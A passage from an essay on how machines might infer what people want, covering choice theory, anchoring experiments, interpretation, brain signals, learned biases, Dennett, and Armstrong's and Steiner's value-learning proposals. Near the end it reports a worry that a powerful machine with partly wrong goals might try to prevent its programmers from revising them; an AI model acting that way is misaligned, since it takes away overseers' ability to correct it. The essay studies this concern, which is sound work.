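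y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in which both x and y are available

Roughly, x P* y means that she never chooses y when x is available. This relation cannot form a cycle. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and that she faces a menu of all three. The presence of x rules out y, the presence of y rules out z, and the presence of z rules out x. She therefore chooses nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she is always willing to choose something.

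This approach stays tidy by giving no answer in many of the cases that matter. Someone who would sell a mug for no less than $7.12 but give up no more than $3.12 to get one has no unambiguous choice between the mug and $5. The person with the ten canteen lunches has no unambiguous choice between doughnut and salad either.

Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to reach more verdicts by pruning, which means discarding choices that deserve no deference. Thoma, who defends the approach, gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie because she doesn't know that it contains no meat. Few people would object to ignoring that choice. But suppose that Nora sets her alarm in the evening and snoozes it when it rings at seven the next morning. One analyst might discard the morning choice as a lapse of self-control, while another might discard the evening choice because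 she properly appreciates the warmth of the bed only in the morning. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a conflict of the same form and say that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". They also admit that analysts may disagree about where to draw the line between an option and its circumstances.

So the normative assumptions are the pruning and the line-drawing. Bernheim and Rangel reply that their method at least shows where two analysts disagree, and that an analyst who can't justify discarding either choice should keep both and accept the ambiguity. That seems sensible, but it gives up on discovery in the contested cases, since a machine that follows this policy would find no answer about Nora's alarm.

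### Whether preferences exist before anyone asks

Purification can only uncover preferences that already exist. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether they do in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). In their best-known experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the sales went ahead for real money, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

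Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. The other products showed the same pattern. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. The irrelevant number changed how much students would pay across the products but had little effect on how they ranked them.

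In a second experiment, participants heard an unpleasant noise through headphones and then said how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. Before they named a price, the experimenters asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The first group demanded about 40 cents on average and the second about 60, and both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. Ignorance of the product can't explain this difference, as it might for the students and the keyboards, because everyone had just heard the noise.

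Ariely and his co-authors concluded that people often don't already know how much something is worth to them. Their first answer is partly arbitrary, and their later answers stay consistent with it. Psychologists call preferences that form as people are asked about them constructed preferences. But the size of the effect is in doubt. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation with ordinary goods in 2012 and found only very weak effects.

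Someone who believes in true valuations could say that the digits only distorted the measurement. A thermometer next to a radiator gives the wrong reading, but the room still has a temperature. One group in the noise experiment heard no opening price, and its average demand fell between those of the other two groups, so perhaps that average was the true value. But these people may have started from whatever sum came to mind, and the experiment can't rule this out.

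This reply makes the normative assumption, which hardly anyone would dispute, that the influence of the digits should be removed and the influence of the wine's quality kept. But removing the influence of the digits does not reveal what, if anything, the keyboard was worth to the student beforehand. The results suggest that some comparative preferences exist before anyone asks about them, but that some monetary valuations do not. For those valuations, the problem may be indeterminacy, meaning that no fact makes one answer correct. Indeterminacy would be worse than underdetermination, because no amount of fingerprinting would help.

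### What makes it true that someone wants something

Philosophers have asked what it takes for a person to have one set of beliefs and desires instead of another. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind or the meaning of his words. He then looked for constraints that would let an interpreter work out Karl's beliefs and desires from those facts. One, the rationalization principle, is that the beliefs and desires should give Karl good reasons for what he does. Another, a principle of charity, is that the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led. Donald Davidson, who also worked on this problem in the 1970s, argued that it makes sense to credit a speaker with beliefs only if the interpreter finds the speaker largely consistent and largely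 right by the interpreter's own standards.

These constraints count against several pairs that simplicity couldn't rule out for Nora. The anti-greedy pair and the mirror image fail because they give her good reasons against everything she does. The indifferent pair gives her no reasons for anything. The greedy pair does give her reasons, but it has her wanting, for its own sake, whatever she happens to do, even under threat. It is hard to think of a life that would lead someone to want that.

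They don't settle which of the two sensible accounts of Nora is right. The accounts differ only over whether the later harm from cake is 0.2 or 0.8, and both give her intelligible reasons without making her strange.

Phrases such as "good reasons" and "ought to desire" make the normative assumption explicit here. Davidson replied that the assumption is necessary. Nobody can measure length without assuming that if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C, and nobody calls that assumption arbitrary, because length would not exist without it. On his view, standards of rationality play the same part for beliefs and desires. This is a convincing answer to somebody who takes the mirror image seriously, but it is less convincing about the cake, since an interpreter who disapproves of cake and one who doesn't could both obey the constraints and still disagree.

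Lewis and Davidson differed over such remaining indeterminacy. Lewis believed, but did not argue, that if the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions, this would prove only that we had not yet found all the constraints. Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But a robot would leave the cake alone on one account of Nora and hide it on the other, whereas the choice of temperature scale doesn't affect decisions such as whether to wear a coat.

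Two further experiments by Evans and colleagues, whose program inferred a preference for the café from a detour, provide some evidence about the constraints that ordinary interpreters use when they explain such behaviour. In one, 120 people learned that a figure on the grid knew the neighbourhood and had twice gone straight to the vegetarian café. Some then watched him set out for the café but end up in a doughnut shop on the way, and the others watched him take the long way round to the café. The first group gave its highest ratings to explanations in which he gave in to temptation, and the second to explanations in which he avoided it.

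In the other experiment, 71 people saw a similar episode without the background and wrote their own explanations. They put less weight on temptation, and more often suggested that he didn't know which shops were open or that he simply liked one of them better. The program's three leading explanations were the same as theirs.

People evidently don't assume that someone most wants whatever he chooses most often, and they interpret his choices differently depending on what they know about his past. But the routes didn't come from a real diner, so the experiments can't show that these interpretations are true, or that preferences exist before anyone elicits them.

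Evans and colleagues used people's readings as their standard, assuming that we are good at judging what others want in simple and familiar settings. This is their normative assumption, and it is reasonable for a choice such as where to eat lunch. The agreement was also looser than it may look. The paper reports a margin of error of 7 points for the small majority who favoured the café, but if each of the 50 readers gave one answer, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split.

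### Looking inside the head

Lewis let his interpreter examine every cell in Karl's body, which gives the interpreter more information than a machine gets from a record of behaviour. The extra information matters because two planners can produce the same policy in different ways. Nora might snooze her alarm after picturing the rest of the morning, or she might do it out of habit when she hears the noise. Someone who could read her brain well enough could tell which, even if she always behaved the same way in both cases.

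Such a reading could also help distinguish between the two accounts of the cake example. At the moment of decision, eating the cake beats declining it by 0.4 if the later harm is 0.2, but by only 0.1 if the harm is 0.8. The two accounts predict the same choice but different degrees of hesitation, which might well be detectable in the brain.

Other rival accounts would still fit the scan. Suppose it shows a harm of 0.1 at the moment of decision. This could be a harm of 0.2 that impatience has halved, or a harm of 0.1 that Nora counts in full. The scan could distinguish the two if her brain stored the figure of 0.2 and then halved it. Even then, it would not show whether the halving was a mistake or an expression of how little she cares about the afternoon.

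Even the mirror image is harder to rule out than one might expect, because a nerve cell's firing doesn't show the sign of what it represents. A cell that fires faster at the sight of cake could be signalling more reward or less cost. A defender would answer that the sign depends on what the signal does, so a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, for instance, is a reward.

That answer is reasonable, but the brain has more than one signal that could count as a preference. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food but still show the facial expressions of enjoyment when they taste sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food without seeming to enjoy it more. If craving and enjoyment are also separate in Nora's response to cake, someone has to decide which of them counts as what she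 wants. The brain-based account needs a normative assumption to make that choice, because it can't be read off anatomy.

A popular alternative to craving and enjoyment is the considered judgment of the slow, reflective part of the mind, which Kahneman called System 2. Infante and colleagues doubt that it can play this role. The fast, automatic System 1 evolved first, so it must have been able to produce fairly successful behaviour by itself. System 2 may mostly help when System 1 runs into difficulty. If so, there is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

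Defenders of the brain-based approach can argue that it greatly narrows the choice. Behaviour alone is compatible with every possible reward function, whereas a good account of the brain might leave three or four candidates, such as craving, enjoyment and considered judgment. That would be a large gain, because people could debate the merits of a few candidates but not of infinitely many. It is still mostly a hope, since nobody can tell from a brain scan how much a person minds feeling sluggish in the afternoon.

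### Learning the errors from data

It may be possible to learn how someone errs from her behavior alone, by watching her do many tasks and looking for a pattern. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids containing good and bad rewards. Some planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. There were twelve types in all, including a noisy version of each.

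The program had to learn both the reward functions and the planner, which it represented with a neural network. Because of the impossibility theorem, Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This did not rule out the mirror image, so they tried two ways of excluding it. In one, the program was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, learned the planner from those, and used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other, the program was given no rewards, but the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust to the data, which amounts to assuming that people are close to optimal.

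They scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan obtained. They also rearranged the walls and checked how well each method then predicted the simulated person's moves.

| Method | Reward obtained, average over all twelve types | Moves predicted correctly, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
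| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner, most rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn the planner from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn the planner without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The program in the last row, which did not assume that people are close to optimal, predicted behaviour better than any of the others but learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. Choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have meant choosing the worst one. The program scored the same 2.6% for every type, which suggests that the network had put all the behaviour into the planner and left the reward function nearly empty.

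Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged, because the neural network did not plan well. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned planner 86.9%. The exact program assumed near-optimal choice, yet still recovered at least 87.5% for every biased type without noise. But its score fell to 8.7% for a person who planned perfectly and then chose with Boltzmann noise, where the learned planner scored 91.4%. A wrong assumption can therefore do almost no harm or ruin the result, and the person's behaviour alone doesn't show which will happen.

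Once a machine knows a person's bias, her errors can help it infer her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who stands near a hole with a prize on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so her move doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the prize she prefers.

Shah and colleagues' method makes the normative assumption either that people are close to optimal or that somebody already knows what they want in some tasks. In the simulation, the second assumption held because the researchers had written the rewards themselves. With real people, someone has to judge what they want. A defender can reply that this is easy for some tasks. Nearly everyone who compares electricity tariffs wants to pay less, so a machine could learn from Nora's bills how she handles complicated prices.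 To apply the result to cake, it would have to assume that she errs about cake as she does about tariffs. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a constant planner very strong, since people probably have different biases for different kinds of task.

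## Choosing a model by what it is for

The attempts to discover what people want all relied on assumptions that the evidence did not supply. Some writers conclude that we should choose a model of a person as an engineer would, by how well it serves its purpose, rather than look for the one true model.

### Predicting people cheaply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

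Dennett adds that an interpreter should assume people believe the truths that matter to them and that they have had a chance to learn. She should also assume they have the usual desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and require a special explanation before attributing a bizarre or harmful one. She should start by assuming perfect rationality and lower her estimate when the person falls short.

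In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains why this is more than a convenient fiction. He prints frames of 900 black and white dots that show a row of black bars with random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each, takes far fewer. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. Wants and beliefs are real in this sense because they let us predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at her, without tracing her nerve impulses. Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict all our movements from physics alone. According to Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Martians who never saw us as having beliefs would still miss objective patterns that only the intentional stance can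 describe.

Several patterns can be real in the same data. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern with many errors, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes but has to do much more calculation, so Jones may get just as rich by placing more bets. Dennett says the better choice depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort one can put in.

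Favoring models that predict with little computation cannot rule out the mirror image of Nora's sensible pair, and neither can favoring short programs. Dennett can still exclude it, because we would need a very special story to explain someone who wants discomfort and constantly fails to get it. But this relies on his rule about which desires people ought to have, a normative assumption much like Lewis's principle of charity.

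### Thermostats and Ella

Dennett accepts that his strategy also works on thermostats, and even on lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) concludes that any object qualifies if we can usefully predict it by assuming it will behave rationally. Many people find this too generous. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", which allows talk of beliefs and wants only when it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat presumably fails this condition, since one simple mechanism already explains everything it does.

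The unity condition is useful for people too. If Nora snoozes her alarm but stays up late and rises cheerfully at weekends, "she wants more sleep" adds little to "she hits the button when it rings". If instead she snoozes her alarm, turns down early meetings, naps on the tram and leaves parties at ten, a single want explains four different habits.

Even then, two interpreters can disagree. Dennett imagines two men, Brown and Jones, whose different accounts of a woman called Ella both predict her behavior well over the years. The accounts fail on different occasions, and each man dismisses his own failures as noise. Brown might predict that Ella will decide to kill herself when Jones does not. Dennett argues that even if Brown is right, his account need not be the truer one overall, since Jones has been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong. There may be no deeper fact that decides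 between them, in which case the observer chooses on what Dennett calls "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds". He therefore rejects Davidson's comparison with temperature scales.

A doctor responsible for Ella's safety has good reason to prefer an account that identifies a risk of suicide, even if it is slightly worse at predicting what she will order for dinner. This choice seems "pragmatic" but not "idiosyncratic", because the reason for it comes from the doctor's job and nearly everyone would accept it.

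### Competent preferences

Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays on value learning, develops a similar idea into a proposal for machines. He calls a preference competent if modelling a person as an agent with that preference is very useful for predicting what she does. His example is a preference for two bananas over one, which is competent if it predicts her behaviour across a wide range of situations. It is incompetent if her answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which she hears the arguments, even if she sincerely says she prefers two.

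Competent preferences can be small and local. Steiner compares them to the ideal gas law, which is useful within certain limits without being fundamental. A machine can therefore learn that Nora likes doughnuts without having a complete theory of her.

As a first attempt at measuring competence, Steiner suggests a subtraction:

competence = bits of predictive usefulness - bits of model complexity

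Without a model, recording each choice between doughnut and salad takes one bit. For the person who chose the doughnut at seven lunches in ten, an efficient code based on those odds needs only 0.88 bits on average, saving 0.12 bits per lunch. If stating her preference and its strength takes five bits, a figure invented for illustration, the total saving exceeds those five bits after 43 lunches. Her colleague takes the salad nine times in ten, which saves 0.53 bits per lunch, so the saving exceeds five bits after ten lunches.

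The temptation model makes the same predictions about the ten lunches as the plain rule but takes more bits to state, so it scores lower. It could score higher once the data include some detours around the doughnut shop.

This measure leaves the modeller a lot of freedom. The modeller has to choose the period and the range of situations over which the predictions count. The modeller also has to define which models are agent-like, since the best predictor of a person might not mention preferences at all, and Steiner admits that his definition of this set is "somewhat magical". The models also need to include human limitations, such as ignorance. Some sequence of physically possible movements would presumably cure cancer, and a model that ignored our ignorance of that sequence would imply that we haven't carried it out because we like cancer.

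Competence also differs from importance. A man may be vague and inconsistent about what he owes his parents but completely predictable about tea. His preference about tea counts as more competent because the measure depends on how useful a preference is for prediction, not on how much it matters to him. Competent preferences can also conflict. Steiner gives the example of wanting bacon and wanting to stay slim, each of which helps to predict what a person does.

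The freedom to choose a model is sometimes harmless. Some trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought out of the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. Any model that predicts the trainers at all well will include a wish for a clean pool. Steiner calls such a preference one-sided, because good models overwhelmingly agree on it. Where there is no consensus, he relies on people's meta-preferences about how a machine should model them.

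### A standard for choosing standards

"Predicts the most for its size" is itself a standard, and someone could ask why it is the right one. A dietician might instead prefer the model whose advice her clients are later glad to have followed. To choose between these standards, she needs another standard, and then a reason to trust that one. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and the sceptics of ancient Greece used it against claims to knowledge. She can keep giving reasons forever, argue in a circle by trusting the standard because it leads her to good models and calling the models good because they meet it, or stop somewhere without further proof.

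Gordon Worley argues in *The Purpose of Purpose* that purpose bridges this gap. He treats a purpose as the target of a feedback process, in which a sensor observes what a system does and a controller adjusts the system to bring it closer to the target. A thermostat works this way, and so does a person trying to stay alive. Worley applies this account to inferring human values from observation, and also mentions the "no free lunch" theorems, some of which show that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. A learner therefore has to favour some possibilities over others. Worley regards this as the problem of the criterion again, and thinks that people can get past it because they already care about something.

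This plausibly explains why people stop asking for reasons. The canteen manager needs to order doughnuts, so she doesn't worry about the foundations of the Boltzmann rule. But explaining a choice doesn't justify it. Suppose somebody sets a bedroom thermostat to 35 degrees by mistake. The target explains why the boiler runs all night, but it gives nobody a reason to want the bedroom that hot. Worley's essay allows for a human equivalent, in which people who have lost their sense of purpose keep carrying out a purpose they no longer endorse. If so, having a purpose in this sense can't be enough to justify what serves it.

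A purpose can conditionally justify the choice of a model. If the aim is to order the right number of doughnuts, the plain rule is better than the temptation model. Two managers with the same aim, budget and records can check this, and if they still disagree, at least one of them has probably made a mistake. This makes the choice much less accidental, because it no longer depends on who happened to write the code. Whether the choice is groundless depends on whether there is any reason to have the aim.

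Worley could reply, correctly, that every chain of justification ends somewhere, including the one for trusting physics. But the justification for physics ends in an aim that almost everyone shares, accurate prediction. People who model human preferences can have different aims, as a tobacco company and a doctor do when they model a smoker.

### The standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues connect purpose to the way developers train language models. When an annotator compares two answers, the developer usually asks her which one follows the instructions better, or which is more truthful or less harmful, not which she would rather have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call her answer a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment, because it rates how good something is as a thing of its kind. For example, someone who hates poetry can still say which of two sonnets is better.

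If that is right, an annotator's comparisons in RLHF are evidence about a standard, and the number b in the Boltzmann rule represents how well she can apply it. The usual description of RLHF is then misleading, because it treats the comparisons as evidence of a reward function in her head and b as a measure of how reliably she gets what she wants.

The wording of the question therefore matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, that is good evidence that they would enjoy the model but poor evidence that a company should build it. They also point out that most annotators may miss certain kinds of discrimination, and a system trained on their judgments of harm would then cause harm. This objection makes sense only if the standard is something annotators can get wrong.

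Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its role. For a system with one narrow task, these are the standards of that task. For a general assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, who

- doesn't assume that she knows what the person wants, or that his wishes in one context carry over to another;
- helps him to make an informed decision when his options are hard to compare, without pretending to know which is best;
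- gives his underlying values priority over a passing request, and lets those values change without manipulating them;
- respects other people, and may refuse to help him harm them.

Role standards don't remove underdetermination. If annotators keep choosing the longer answer, their choices can't show whether thoroughness is part of being helpful or whether the length just impressed them. But a role's standards, unlike a person's wants, are public, so the company can reread the instructions it gave, ask users whether the long answers helped, and rewrite the instructions if they didn't.

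A more serious difficulty is that a good assistant needs to know what the person values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the system must still learn each user's preferences, which they treat as separate from learning how to assist. So the standards can require an assistant to respect Nora's values, but the assistant still needs a preference model to find out what they are.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) builds on this criticism. The researchers scored 94 papers on value alignment against a list of questions, starting with whether the paper says what values are. Most don't, and use preferences as a stand-in. The sample probably exaggerates this pattern, because every paper in it cites at least one of four well-known works, most of which are about training on human comparisons. It also stops at 2024. Even so, the review suggests that many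 researchers have not said which standard their comparisons are supposed to measure.

Smart and colleagues also found that developers increasingly use language models instead of people to make the comparisons. They worry that this could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values built into a system. This shift also strengthens the case for talking about standards, since it is unclear whose preferences a language model's comparisons would reveal.

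### One smoker, three models

Suppose Marek buys a packet of cigarettes at the kiosk by his tram stop on about nine days in ten. On the other 36 days of the year he is trying to quit, in three attempts of twelve days each. Three companies have records of this. The numbers in this example are invented.

A shopping assistant has to fill Marek's basket with what he would have bought. The Boltzmann rule with b = 1 gives cigarettes a lead of ln(9), or about 2.2, but an assistant that ordered a packet every day would be wrong on 36 days a year. A simpler rule, to order whatever he bought the day before, would be wrong only on the first day of each attempt to quit and the day he starts again. It would make six mistakes a year, even though it includes no estimate of what Marek wants.

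Those six days matter most for a quitting aid. Marek installs one on the first morning of his fourth attempt. In its model, a packet brings him 3 units of pleasure now and 8 units of harm later, but at the kiosk he counts later harm at a tenth of its size. The packet then seems worth 3 - 0.8 = 2.2 to him, although overall it is worth 3 - 8 = -5. This model fits his purchases as well as the Boltzmann rule did. Because the packet's overall value is negative, the aid suggests getting off the tram one stop early to avoid the kiosk. With the shopping assistant's model, it would have treated each attempt to quit as a slip and helped him return to the kiosk.

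An insurer that wants to know how likely Marek is to be smoking in ten years can use statistics about people with three failed attempts, and needs no reward function. But if it decides to pay customers to quit, it has to predict how he would respond. On the quitting aid's model, he would be as likely to skip the packet as to buy it if he were paid 2.2 units on the day or 22 units at the end of the year. On a model without discounting, 2.2 units would be enough in either case. The insurer could try both schemes to see which model predicts better.

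All three companies can defend their choices. They don't have to agree about whether Marek "really" wants to smoke, because none of their jobs depends on a general answer. Danger arises when one company reuses another's model, or when one system does several of the jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly expect reward models to work only in contexts like the one in which people made the judgments.

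### When predictions agree

The insurer's experiment can separate a model with discounting from one without it, but it can't separate the quitting aid's model from a third model that has exactly the same numbers and treats living for the moment as part of what Marek wants. Both predict the same purchases and the same response to every payment scheme, but on the third model the packet is worth 2.2 to him all things considered, so the aid should leave him alone. Good prediction was no guide to wants in Shah and colleagues' simulation either.

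A defender of the purpose-based view can reply that prediction is not the only measure of usefulness. An aid that endorsed every cigarette would be no use for quitting, however well it predicted Marek. This is a good reply, but it changes the view. Dennett's bets and Steiner's bits measure how well a model predicts, and neither measure favours one of the two models over the other. The reason to choose the quitting aid's model is the aim of helping Marek to quit, so any defence of the model depends on a defence of that aim.

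### Whose purpose counts

A model's purpose also depends on somebody's preference. The shopping assistant's owner may earn money on every packet, and would then prefer a model in which the first day of an attempt to quit is a good day to offer a discount. That model could serve its purpose very well, so if purpose alone justified a model, the owner's model of Marek would be as well justified as Marek's own.

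Choosing the model by Marek's own purpose, on the grounds that he has to live with the result, brings back the original problem, because the machine has to find out what his purpose is. Installing a quitting aid is behaviour that also has to be interpreted, since he may have done it only to please his wife.

A purpose is usually much easier to establish than a full set of preferences, so the circularity is less serious than it looks. Somebody who installs a quitting aid, sets a date and tells his friends has given strong evidence about one narrow question, whether he wants to quit. Interpreting that evidence still takes assumptions, but they are modest and few people would dispute them. Roles also help establish a purpose. People expect a pharmacist to warn them about dangerous combinations of drugs, even if the owner of the pharmacy would rather sell more. Such standards don't simply express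 one party's wishes, especially if everyone affected has helped to negotiate them.

The purpose-based view is least helpful for a general assistant, which has no single job. Suppose Marek uses one assistant for both his shopping and his health. On the fourth day of trying to quit smoking, he tells it to order a packet of cigarettes. As a shopping assistant, it should place the order, but as a quitting aid, it should try to talk him out of it. Ideally, it would put his values ahead of a passing request, but it would first have to know whether this request is one. It could have asked him on the first morning, before the craving began, how to treat such a request.

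## Letting people decide how they are modelled

If the assistant had asked Marek on the first morning, he would have answered with a meta-preference, which is a preference about his own preferences or about how others read, rank or combine them. By saying "If I ask for cigarettes this week, ignore me", he would have told the assistant which of his other wishes to count.

Some researchers think that answers like this should decide which preference model a machine uses. Their proposal applies where prediction can't help choose between models, as with the two models of Marek that differ only over whether his impatience is a lapse. Marek may have an opinion about which is right. Since the machine's actions will affect his life, his opinion is a better reason for choosing a model than a programmer's default or a company's sales target.

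### Wants inside a mental model

Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored the impossibility theorem, set out a full procedure in a 2019 research agenda. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that interviewed him about the agenda, describes the procedure as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the machine does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combining the results.

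Armstrong's own theorem shows that behaviour fits every reward function, so he defines preferences by the mental models people use when they imagine how things might turn out. A partial preference compares two situations in such a model that differ in only one respect. "I wish I were rich rather than poor" is a partial preference, and so is the thought that makes someone avoid an alley where she might meet a mugger. Each is weighted by how strongly the person feels. Armstrong calls this definition a normative assumption and accepts that nothing forces anyone to adopt it.

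An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows what the definition could achieve. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want his money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big, in which case she expects to lose because he seems so confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

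Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could see which program she was running would know what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could also watch her play a hand in which she already knew Bob's cards, though inferring what she wants from that hand takes normative assumptions too.

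Reading the program helps only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for Alice's chance of winning, and brain cells have no labels. This is the symbol grounding problem, the question of what makes an internal symbol stand for something in the world. Armstrong proposes looking for correlations. If some pattern in Alice's head reliably occurs when she has good cards, the machine can take it to mean good cards. But he warns that someone with enough freedom in choosing patterns could find one to match almost anything. Until brain scans improve a great deal, a machine would mostly have to rely on what people say in situations where they are likely to be honest.

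It would also have to ask Marek about his preferences, because most of the time he isn't thinking about cigarettes. But asking about a preference can create it. Armstrong therefore uses only "one-step hypotheticals", questions too short to put someone in an unusual state of mind. "Would you want a cigarette after an argument with your boss?" would qualify, but an hour of guided conversation about personal freedom would not. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, however certain the person feels.

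The machine corrects for false beliefs as well. If a man wants to date a woman because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the machine records the wishes for happiness and respect. If he is wrong about what dating her would bring, it steers him away from her. So the procedure gives the machine considerable authority over him before it consults any of his meta-preferences.

### Building one utility function

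The machine next groups similar partial preferences, extends them to situations the person has never considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, such as an altruist with murderous urges who might do charity work and play violent computer games. Armstrong suggests a different formula for preferences about what sort of person to be. It gives a low score if any one of these preferences is poorly satisfied, so that extra generosity can't easily make up for lost honesty.

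Meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Marek's wish for a cigarette has a weight of 3 and his wish to stay healthy a weight of 2, so the cigarette takes priority. If he strongly wants his cravings to count for less, the machine might halve the 3 to 1.5, and health would take priority. If he wants this only vaguely, the machine might reduce the 3 by a tenth to 2.7, and the cigarette would still take priority. Armstrong intends this second result because he doesn't want a faint wish to live up to some formal standard to overrule a strong love for a particular person.

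People can also have preferences about the method used to model them. A philosopher might want simple principles to get extra weight. Such a meta-preference can increase its own weight, because "I want simple values" is itself a simple value. To prevent this, Armstrong orders meta-preferences so that each affects only those below it, and supplies a standard method for combining the ones at the top. He leaves preferences that refer to themselves as an open problem. A person's own views can therefore change the result a great deal, but the process still begins with a rule that Armstrong chose.

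The end product is a single utility function. Armstrong wants the machine to have one, though he doesn't claim that people do, because he expects utility functions to survive self-modification better than other kinds of goal, and because they are easier to apply in new situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. A woman deciding between emigrating and caring for her father may have no rate at which she would trade one for the other, so a machine that adds them up has to invent one.

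Armstrong says he is constructing this function rather than finding it. He knows of no method for discovering a uniquely correct one, and thinks it would be very dangerous to proceed as if such a method existed. Different ways of grouping and scaling Marek's preferences would produce different functions, and Armstrong admits that his method rests on a few arbitrary choices. He aims for a result that is adequate and avoids disaster. It won't necessarily be admirable, because the procedure removes factual mistakes but not vices, so a bigot's utility function will be bigoted. When he published the agenda, he estimated a little over a 10% chance that this route could lead to safe AI.

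### Assumptions as labels

In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) restate the need for assumptions in machine-learning terms. In unsupervised learning, a program looks for patterns in raw data. In supervised learning, every example has a label giving the correct answer, and in semi-supervised learning only some do. Gorman and Armstrong claim that value learning "must be at least semi-supervised", with normative assumptions as the labels.

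One of their examples is the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. This assumption is so obvious that a programmer might build it in without noticing. Meta-preferences can be labels too, such as "moral values are more important than tastes" or "remove my unconscious prejudices". Other labels specify how to extend preferences to unexpected situations.

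The comparison is useful, but the two cases differ in one way. If someone labels a photograph of a dog "cat", other people can look at the photograph and correct the label. If Marek labels his craving a lapse, other people have nothing comparable to check. The authority of his label comes from the fact that he gave it, rather than from its accuracy.

Gorman and Armstrong think that nobody could list all the assumptions. They expect programmers to try some, see what the machine does, and revise them. Throughout this process the machine has partly wrong goals, and they worry that a powerful machine might try to prevent further revisions.

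### Steiner's version

Steiner argues in *Goodhart*, the closing essay of his series, that people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way "with no deep justification needed". He says there are no True Values behind the various models of a person, so the AI should learn how people want it to model them. He considers it a failure in itself to model people in a way they disapprove of. He challenges anyone with a favourite method for detecting values to write down how it models people and why that way is good, and then to compare it with reasonable alternatives.

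This is convincing for some wishes. If Nora doesn't want her robot to treat what she mumbles at seven in the morning as an instruction, she doesn't need a theory of the mind to justify this. But if a gambler wants the machine to assume that he knows which horse will win, his wish isn't enough, because it depends on a claim about horses. A person's wishes seem to matter most in deciding whether an influence counts as a lapse, and not at all in settling matters of fact.

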